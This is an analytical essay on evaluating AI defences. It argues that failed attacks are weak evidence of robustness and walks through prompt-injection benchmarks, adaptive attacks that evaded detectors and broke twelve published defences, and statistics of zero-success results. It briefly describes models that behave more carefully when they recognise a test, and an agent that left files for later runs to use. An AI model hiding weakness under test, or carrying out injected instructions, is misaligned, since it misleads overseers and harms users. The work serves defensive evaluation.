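# Why a failed attack is weak evidence that an AI defence is strong

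## How defences are tested and why an attack can fail

A defence for an AI system is any measure meant to keep people from making the system misbehave, such as a filter on what it reads, special training or a limit on the actions it can take. Developers mostly test a defence by running a set of attacks against the defended system and reporting the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts (or, in some tests, of attacked cases) that reach the attacker's goal. A rate near zero can make the defence look strong.

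Inferring that a defence is strong because an attack failed has often proved wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then fell to more powerful attacks. An attack can fail because the defence is sound, but also because the attack was badly aimed, the agent was clumsy, the scoring rule was too strict or something left over from the previous run interfered. The results table shows the same zero in every case.

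### Three kinds of attack

Much of the early research dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. With images the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice, while the classifier's answer changes from a stop sign to a speed limit sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version. Take an input $x$, a measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$ and a small allowance $\epsilon$. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and the classifier mislabels it. One common measure of robustness is then the worst loss $L$ that an attacker can inflict on the classifier $f$ within the allowance, averaged over inputs $x$ with true labels $y$:

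$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

The maximum is over every permitted alteration, and usually nobody can compute it exactly, so testers use the most damaging alteration their attack found instead. A poor attack misses more damaging alterations, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

Language models brought two more kinds of attack, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break the rules its developer set. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the agent carries them out. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by sending mail or moving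 money. Injection works because a language model takes in everything as text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

### What the attacker may know and do

No defence can withstand an attacker who can rewrite the model's parameters or the filter. A claim about a defence therefore needs a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and resources of the attacker the defence is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. A researcher who beats a defence by a route that its threat model excluded has learned something useful about the system, but has not refuted the claim.

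Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's numerical scores for each possible answer or only the final text. Some attackers fall in between and know, for example, the architecture but not the parameters.

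Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This rule is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about ciphers in 1883. Designs leak, but a defender can quickly change a key. Carlini and colleagues therefore let the defender keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are acceptable, provided the attacker knows how the system draws them. A single fixed random offset added to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker who knows the output without the offset can find the offset by subtraction.

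This is also why testers distinguish a static attack, which is fixed before the defence is known and not changed in response to it, from an adaptive attack, which is designed or revised to defeat the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and exceeded a 90% success rate against most of them, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported rates near zero.

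### One email, from attempt to score

An agent that reads its user's mail might be protected by a filter that inspects each email and halts the run if it detects an injection. In a test, the user asks for a summary of the inbox, which includes an attacker's email with an instruction to forward confidential messages to an outside address. If the filter lets that email through, the agent reads it and may or may not obey. If it obeys, it calls its mail-sending tool, and a new message appears in the outbox. A scoring program compares the mailbox before and after the run, checks the difference against the attacker's goal, and records a success or a failure.

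Debenedetti and colleagues built their benchmark on this pattern. It pairs user tasks with attacker goals in four simulated settings (office work, workplace chat, travel booking and banking). The first version has 629 pairs. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The public competition *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many attempts fail at each stage. Participants attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences, most of them detectors. The main phase drew about 371,000 submissions, and the assistant retrieved the attacker's email in about 362,000 of them. The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with emails that a detector had flagged, so the counts show what those emails would have achieved without a detector.

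| Stage reached | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the mail-sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address correct as well | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content correct as well | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 at the bottom of the "not flagged" column were successes, less than 1% of all submissions. It would be easy to credit the defences with the other 99%. But add up the bottom row. Roughly 24,400 submissions got the assistant to send the right message to the right address, and detectors flagged about 88% of those. That is a respectable result and a good deal more modest than 99%. The remaining 346,000 or so came to nothing whether or not a detector fired. (Part of the contest used a defence that works through the wording and layout of the prompt and flags nothing, and some of the 346,000 belong to its credit.)

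### Why the email can fail although a weakness exists

The simplest reason an attack can fail is a flaw in the attack itself. Debenedetti and colleagues tried the same injection on the same agent with small changes in how it addressed the model. The injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it used the neutral terms "the model" and "the user", but in only 23.7% when it called the model by a competitor's name. A tester who had made that mistake would have reported the agent as about twice as safe.

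The contrast is starker in more recent models. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, includes attacks that act through the web environment, such as pop-ups and distractions. Across four types of these attacks, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with the planted content at most 5.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. Direct prompt injection reached the attacker's goal against the same two models in 32.5% and 32.9% of attacks. A tester who used only the web-environment attacks would have concluded that both models were nearly immune.

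Even if the agent tries to obey the email, it may fail to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection works. One of their attacks told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. Its success rate was 0%, but the agent often did one of the two. In *ANGLER*, agents engaged with pop-up attacks 52.4% of the time and completed the attacker's goal 17.1% of the time. Some benchmarks therefore report both stages. WASP, a test for web agents, reports how often the injection diverts the agent at any point and how often the agent finishes the injected task, as *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains.

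An attack may also fail because the agent asks before acting. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt. In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete. The researchers therefore ran their experiments with a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

The scoring program can also record a failure when harm has occurred. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives an example very close to the mail agent. The attacker wants every unread email forwarded, and the benchmark's check accepts only a complete copy sent to the right address. If the agent omits one email or misspells the address, the attack counts as failed, even though the agent has sent out the user's emails. *PromptArmor* (2025) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out every injected step. An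 AI judge could replace the rigid check, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well.

An attack can also be scored as a failure because its outcome was checked too early. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed a fixed sequence of agent actions in which a service accepted a request and carried it out a fraction of a second later. Scoring when the run stopped gave 50 successes out of 200, while scoring after the request had gone through gave 200. They built the delays in deliberately, so the figures demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is. A forwarded email would be missed in the same way if scoring took place while it was still in a queue.

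An earlier trial can distort the result of a later one. For example, the first attack may have made the agent delete the messages that the next attack targets, or the filter may have put the sender on a blocklist. This effect is called carry-over, and the remedy is a reset, which restores the system and its surroundings to the same starting condition. Casheekar and Tangirala tested for carry-over with pairs of runs. When both runs in a pair used the same service, a delayed write from the first changed the second from a recorded success to a recorded failure in 150 of 200 pairs. With a verified reset, this happened in none. Carry-over can also help an attacker. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left instructions and files that later runs found and used.

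Finally, the defence may react to signs of the test. In the second phase of their competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues added a blocklist of attacks from the first phase, along with close paraphrases. This is a sensible precaution in deployment, but anyone who tested the blocklist by replaying first-phase emails would get a high score that meant very little for new attacks. A language model can do something similar without a list if it recognises that its input is probably part of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then becomes more careful, its score will overstate how well it resists attacks in real use.

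The tester hopes that an attack failed because the defence stopped it and would stop it again. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, separates this explanation from the others by reporting two figures. Across its main attacks, the average success rate fell from 85.5% without the defence to 0.7% with it, while the defence neutralised an average of 93.1% of attacks. If both averages cover the same attacks, around six in a hundred failed even though the defence had not neutralised them, because the agent sometimes ignores injected content on its own. The high success rate without the defence shows that the attacks could work. In one setting of an additional test on WASP, the undefended agent fell for the attack only once, so blocking it there proves very little.

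Most reports of a zero attack success rate give less detail. *LivePI* (2026) reports 0% for an agent after researchers added a two-layer defence and reran their attack suites. The test settings included email accounts and crypto wallets. The defence may really be that strong, but nobody can tell from the figure alone.

### Would a real attacker meet the same condition?

An obstacle that stops an attack in testing protects the user if a real attacker, trying the same thing against the deployed system, would run into it too. Otherwise it is an artefact of the test. This distinction is more useful than whether each of these reasons looks like an error or like luck.

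Whether the cause of a failed attack would also protect real users often depends on how the system will run. An agent that asks before moving money protects its user if the operator deploys it with the prompt used in the test, but not if the operator tells it to act without asking. An agent too clumsy to carry out the attack protects its user until the next model upgrade. A blocked sender is a real obstacle if the live service also blocks senders, though perhaps a small one for an attacker who can open a new account. A scoring rule that counts an attack as failed when the money goes to the wrong account protects nobody, because the rule applies only in the test and the user has still lost the money.

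Researchers disagree about how generous a threat model should be. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects to tests that let the attacker change the agent's surroundings at will, because they overstate what attackers can do. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with more time, resources or luck. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns access and the other two concern effort. An attacker who can only send emails cannot edit the victim's calendar, so a test that allows it exaggerates the danger. But the same attacker can read a published description of the filter and keep writing emails for a month.

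Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants how each defence worked and what counted as success. They withheld the system prompt and the exact names of the assistant's tools, which an outsider would normally lack. After every submission, they also told participants which of its objectives it had met. Few real attackers would get this feedback, so in that respect the contest was probably a harder test of the defences than ordinary use would be.

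## How much a failed attack should change our confidence

One successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a failed attack cannot prove that it has none, because robustness is a claim about every attack the threat model permits and a tester has tried only some of them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. A failed attack can still be evidence of robustness. We can calculate how strong that evidence is, and the result depends mostly on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defence was weak.

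### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that in computer security generally, a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because people want protection to last and an attack may still come. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years neither show that the password was safe nor refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe.

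One successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient to keep attackers out. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary, a critic would have to point to a system that is secure without it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley concludes that security advice can only grow, since new attacks give reasons to add measures and no observation can justify dropping one.

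A paper that presents a defence for an AI system usually claims that the defence is sufficient, and that claim can in principle be refuted. How easily depends on the wording. Herley's example of an evasive condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which is so vague that nobody could ever show it had been met. If a paper instead claims that a filter stops injected emails from an outsider who has read the filter's source code and may send a thousand messages, a tester knows exactly what would refute it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do.

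A successful attack counts against a defence only if the success is genuine. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages and sent them to Vicuna, an open-weight model. A check that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes. When they read one selected response for each request, they found that in 31 of them the model had merely translated the request back into English.

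### A test that could hardly have gone wrong

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) starts from a minimal requirement for a passed test to support a claim. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim, and had little or no ability to find flaws in it, then the agreement is "bad evidence, no test".

One of her examples is a set of cancer trials at Duke University, for which over 100 patients signed up. The researchers had a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. According to a student whistleblower, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the model predicted no better than chance. The original validation had looked good, but it would have done so whether or not the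 model worked.

The full requirement in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) is that the data agree with the claim and that the claim would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. A zero attack success rate easily meets the first condition. The second requires a high probability that the attack would have beaten the defence if the defence were weak. That probability is the power of the attack.

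### The weight of one failure

Suppose that a defence is either strong, so that the attack never beats it, or weak, so that the attack succeeds with probability $q$. If the defence is strong, a failure is certain. If it is weak, a failure has probability $1-q$. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds after one failure:

$$\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{failure})}=\frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{1}{1-q}$$

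The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. A failed attack multiplies the odds that the defence is strong by this ratio, which can be barely above one. A successful attack would have reduced those odds to zero, whatever $q$ was, because in this model no attack beats a strong defence.

| Power of the attack ($q$) | Odds of "strong" multiplied by | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
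|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 92% |

The right-hand column is for a tester who starts out sceptical, which is reasonable because many published defences have been broken by attacks designed for them. This tester needs to see a very good attack fail just to reach 50% confidence that the defence is strong.

Anything that makes attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength lowers $q$. If a weak defence recognises that it is being tested with probability $d$ and then blocks the attack, the power falls to $q(1-d)$. With $q=0.9$ and $d=0.8$, the power is 0.18, and a failed attack raises a tester's confidence that the defence is strong from 50% to about 55%. A tester who didn't know about the recognition would report 91%. If the agent fails at half of the tasks it is tricked into attempting, or the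 scoring program misses half of the successful attacks, the power falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the justified confidence from 91% to 65%.

Mayo would accept the role of $q$ here but not the final percentage, because on her account a claim can be probable and still poorly tested. Suppose experts already think a defence is 95% likely to be strong. A failed attack with $q=0.1$ raises that figure only to about 95.5%, so it would be a mistake to cite the test as the reason for their confidence. Readers can't see this from the percentage alone, so a report on a defence should state the power of the attack (or an honest guess at it) separately from any overall judgement.

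### Why ten failures may count as one

If repeated attempts at a weak attack are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten failures at $q=0.1$ multiply the odds by $1/0.9^{10}$, or about 2.9, which raises a tester's confidence in the defence from 50% to 74%. A single failure at $q=0.9$ would raise it more.

The ten attempts might instead share one cause of failure, such as the same wrong name for a tool, so that they either all work or all fail. Against a weak defence, the batch then has a 10% chance of success, and the tester's confidence that the defence is strong is 53% after ten failures, the same as after one. Effects left over from an early attempt can also be the shared cause, if they block all the later ones. *HAVE* (2026), a tool for checking software exploits, resets the target machine before every trial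 so that its designers can treat the trials as independent.

The same arithmetic applies to checks on the scoring. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, show that the likelihood ratios of two successive checks on whether an attack worked can be multiplied together, but that the second check adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first.

Most real cases lie somewhere between full independence and a single shared cause. Let $c$ be the probability that some common cause blocks every attempt against a weak defence. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the probability that all $n$ fail is

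$$c+(1-c)(1-q)^n$$

As $n$ grows, the second term approaches zero and only $c$ remains. If we start from even odds, our confidence therefore can't exceed $1/(1+c)$, however many attempts the tester makes.

Suppose again that $q=0.9$ and a weak defence has a 0.8 probability of recognising a test. If it recognises each attack independently, ten failures raise the tester's confidence that the defence is strong from 50% to 88%. But if it recognises the whole test from some fixed feature, such as an obviously fake company name, it recognises all the attacks or none of them. One failure then raises confidence to 55%, and a million failures raise it only to 56%. The results table would look the same in both cases.

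A blind spot in the attack has the same effect. Mayo (2025) criticises the habit of comparing a claim with a single rival when other rivals remain. Seeing one white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out 80% or 30%. The derivation above can have the same problem if "weak" covers only some of the ways a defence can fail. Suppose a tester considers only weaknesses in handling ordinary text and has an attack that finds them 90% of the time. After two failed attacks, the formula gives a 99% probability that the defence is strong. If half of all weak defences fail only on text inside images, which this attack never uses, the correct probability is 66%, and more text attacks can raise it only to 67%. The later failures mostly show that any remaining weakness is of a kind the attack cannot find.

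### No successes in many trials

When many attempts all fail, we can calculate an upper limit on the attack's success rate instead of sorting defences into strong and weak. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/n$ for large $n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true success rate were higher, we would see no successes in $n$ attempts less than 5% of the time.

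Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. The paper credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. After 30 operations without complications, the upper limit on a surgeon's complication rate is still about 10%.

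The limit can be far above the true rate, and even a small true rate can be serious. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. If they find none, the rule of three gives a limit of three in a million, which is correct but 3,000 times the true rate. Ordinary users might never notice such a flaw, but attackers do not choose inputs at random, and once they find one that works, they can use it every time.

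Even an unskilled attacker can benefit from a low success rate by trying repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues give the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds as $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 90 times has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

They also ran the experiment, sending 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open-weight model. When the model answered each request once, an AI judge found no harmful answers. When it answered each request 100 times at an ordinary default setting for randomness, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. These results are compatible. By the rule of three, 50 attempts without a success are consistent with a rate of up to 6% per answer. If all requests were equally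 hard, a rate of 0.7% would be enough for 100 answers to include a harmful one half the time. The 50% result deserves some caution because the researchers had not established their judge's accuracy, and some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

The 95% in the rule is also not the probability that the true rate lies below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero. After 15,000 attempts without a success, for example, two common neutral priors give average estimates of about 0.007% and 0.003%, a twofold difference that comes entirely from the choice of prior. Winkler and colleagues recommend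 using what is already known about the case, which for AI defences includes how earlier defences fared.

### Fifteen thousand attacks without a leak

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest clean results so far. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets into a chatbot's hidden instructions and had a second language model try to extract them. Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that scored best, and used them and the chatbot's replies to write the next ten.

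The researchers compared nine configurations, including no defence, warnings in the hidden instructions, screening of the user's messages, and an output filter that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions. After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly good. In longer campaigns, every defence except the output filter failed, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Leak scores stayed near zero for a long stretch, then jumped to near-complete disclosure within one round.

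The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks when they used the output filter, either alone or with all the other defences. They ran each of these two configurations three times for 500 rounds. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the reported figure may refer to each configuration. By the rule of three, no leaks in 15,000 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate per attempt. That limit is impressively low, but it holds only if the attempts were independent, and only for attacks sampled in the same way.

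The trials were not independent, since each round's attacks descended from those of earlier rounds, so a more cautious estimate would count campaigns instead of messages. None of the three campaigns against the filter on its own found a leak, which is compatible with a chance of up to 63% that the next one will. This figure is probably too pessimistic, because it ignores everything that happened within each campaign, but it shows how much the 0.02% figure depends on assuming independence. The sudden breakthroughs are another reason for caution. Before a single attack broke it in round 277, one defence had survived 2,760 attacks without a major leak, and the rule of three would have put its leak rate at no more than 0.11%.

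The restriction to similar attacks matters at least as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that has no meaning until someone specifies the attacker's goals, the conditions and how results are combined. Here the attacker sent single messages and saw only the replies, so the 0.02% doesn't apply to an attacker who builds up a conversation over several turns.

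A more basic problem, which Deep and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the filter and the scoring program check for leaks in much the same way, by looking for stretches of the hidden text in the response. If the chatbot gave away a secret in reworded or encoded form, the filter could let it through and the scoring program could record no leak. The test's power to detect such leaks was close to zero, however many attacks were run. It had more power to detect word-for-word copies, but a filter that blocks every response containing the secret will obviously block those. The 15,000 attacks could mainly have exposed a bug in the filter or a mismatch between the two programs, so the experiment comes close to what Mayo calls no test.

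We learn even less about the filter from the combined configuration. When the researchers removed the filter and kept the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, and the worst scored 0.10, below the 0.30 that a single exposed secret would have scored. So the other defences apparently kept the secrets safe without the filter, and it may never have had a secret to block.

Output filtering may still be a good idea. The filter compares text using fixed rules that an attacker cannot change through prompting, which is a better argument for it than the absence of successful attacks.

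### When failures do add up

A tester can still learn something from a failed attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and cannot, this is strong evidence that the system won't misbehave through unforeseen chance events. An adversary who searches for the one-in-a-billion input is much more likely to find it than someone who samples at random. Mayo (2004) makes the general point that when a test detects no error, this is a good indication that the error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it had it been present.

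Suppose three teams attack a defence by different methods, each with a 70% chance of success if the defence is weak, and their failures have no common cause. Three failures multiply the odds that the defence is strong by $1/0.3^3$, or about 37. A tester who was 50% confident that the defence was strong would become 97% confident, and one who was 10% confident would become 80% confident. The failure of these three good attacks is far stronger evidence than the failure of ten poor ones, and stronger than the failure of any number of attacks that share a serious blind spot.

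Varied attacks help because they are less likely to all fail for the same reason. A team that attacks through images is unlikely to miss the same weaknesses as a team that writes emails, and people who build their own test environment won't inherit a bug from someone else's. Running the same program more times doesn't have this benefit. So a tester with a fixed attack budget will often learn more from trying a second method, even a somewhat weaker one, than from doubling the attempts with the first.

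The 70% figure is an assumption. Attackers who have never beaten a comparable defence have little basis for claiming it, and several teams can overestimate themselves at once. Independence is also hard to check, since teams read the same papers and often use the same models to write their attacks. Testers can address these problems with the calculation's inputs, for instance by running the attack against a system with a known weakness. More tests cannot remove Herley's objection, however. The evidence supports the claim that a defence withstands a stated class of attackers under stated conditions, but someone may still invent an attack outside that class.

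## Attacks that were not fitted to the defence

According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers usually test a defence for a language model in one of two ways. Some replay a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier systems. Others run a general-purpose search for new attacks, with a small attack budget (the queries, computing time or human hours an attacker may use) and without adapting the search to the defence. Both methods tend to produce weak attacks, so the failure of those attacks is little evidence that the defence is strong.

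### What a list of old attacks measures

An attack gets onto a list because it once beat some other system. The developer of a mail filter can read the list too, and will often train the filter on it or on something similar. Replaying the list then shows whether the filter recognises familiar wording, but a real attacker can write an email nobody has seen before. Nasr and colleagues add that the existing lists are small and therefore easy to overfit to, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

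Old attacks also work less often against a different target, even if nobody has trained it to resist them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. In each scenario, the defending model does a small job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, using material that the attacker partly controls. The researchers then replayed 62 successful attacks unchanged, three times against each of three models. The attacks worked in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model each had originally beaten, but in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two.

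Transfer also depended on which model the attacks came from. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A list of attacks collected on one model can therefore be a reasonable test of some models but nearly useless for testing others.

### Propose, observe, score, revise

In most adaptive attacks, the attacker tries an input, observes how the defended system responds, scores how close the input came to the goal, revises it, and repeats. With the mail agent, for example, the attacker would make an email's wording less conspicuous if the filter blocked it, or more persuasive if the agent read the email and ignored it.

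The score has to reward partial progress. If all failed attempts get the same score, the attacker can't tell a promising email from a hopeless one, and the search is little better than guessing. For their automated search, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

An adaptive attacker usually makes more attempts at each case than a list contains, so Jain and colleagues tested whether persistence explains its success. They gave two attackers the same limit of 15 attempts per battle. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them won 13 of 36 battles, while the one that could not won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defending model approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins against none would still show that persistence alone does not explain the result. The comparison covers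 only three of the scenarios.

A general search does run this loop, but it may be pursuing the wrong goal. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, give a clear example. They started from a well-known search method that uses a model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. The method needs white-box access and tends to produce gibberish. A filter that looks for improbable text catches gibberish easily, so against that filter they switched to a method that writes more fluently. Against detectors, they gave the search a second objective, which was to make the detector classify the text as harmless. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks. It flagged 1% of the revised ones on one agent and 10% on another. (Some defences make the gradients useless without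 removing the weakness, which the next section takes up.)

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences in this way, on 100 cases and two agents built on small open-weight models. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence. Against the first agent, the original attacks had succeeded in 56% of cases with no defence and in 12% with one of the defences. Against the second agent, they had succeeded in only 9% of cases without any defence, so almost any defence would have looked effective against them.

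These attackers could see all the parameters of the agent and the defence, and they computed a separate string for each case. The results show that the weaknesses exist, but an outsider attacking a commercial model would have to find them by other means.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, chose their 12 defences to cover four common approaches:

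- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markers to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that inspect what goes into or comes out of the model.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check and rely on the attacker not knowing what it contains.

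Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. An injection cannot then change the plan, so the attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers note that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Still, the failure of the 12 well-known defences they tested does not show that every known defence fails.

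They used four families of attack. Gradient attacks, described above, remain unreliable on text, and the team used them only against RPO. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model writes inputs and a training program adjusts the model's parameters according to the scores. The search attack keeps a pool of promising inputs, which a language model rewrites repeatedly, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family relies on human attackers. For each defence, the researchers picked whichever attacks seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

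MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case. That attack also succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of cases against RPO. When the four detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks got past three of them in about 90% of scenarios or more, and past PIGuard in 71%. Attacks on MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked, so fitting the attack to this defence added 19 percentage points.

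In the most quoted comparison, static attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. These figures depend a good deal on which model the defence was protecting. The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the benchmark's static attack worked, followed by the share in which the search found a working attack.

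| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
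| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% attack success rate is for Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely made a difference even to the fixed attack. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a researcher who tested on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a defence that did nothing.

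GPT-5 Mini is also where the search did worst. The search broke 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it, so Spotlighting may have helped there, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect a larger budget would bring high success rates on this model too, but they didn't test this.

They also warn that the results for different defences are not necessarily comparable, because they tested each defence with its original procedure, and the benchmarks and the attacker's goals differ. RPO's 98% comes from a jailbreak test and PIGuard's 71% from an injection test, so the figures don't show which defence is better. The study was designed to find out whether the original claims held up, which only requires comparing each defence with its own earlier results.

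For the human attacks, the team ran an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, but nobody told them whether a defence was present. Together, they beat every challenge. Counting submissions instead of challenges would give a very different impression, since at most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any model.

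### How large the gap is in later studies

Studies from 2026 also find that adaptive attacks do better than static ones, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers measured it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The most successful static attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The gap was 20.1 percentage points on this model and 11.5 on a second small model.

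The two averages come from different sets of cases. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. That selection would have raised the success rate even if the attacks had stayed the same, so part of the 20-point gap is probably not due to adaptation.

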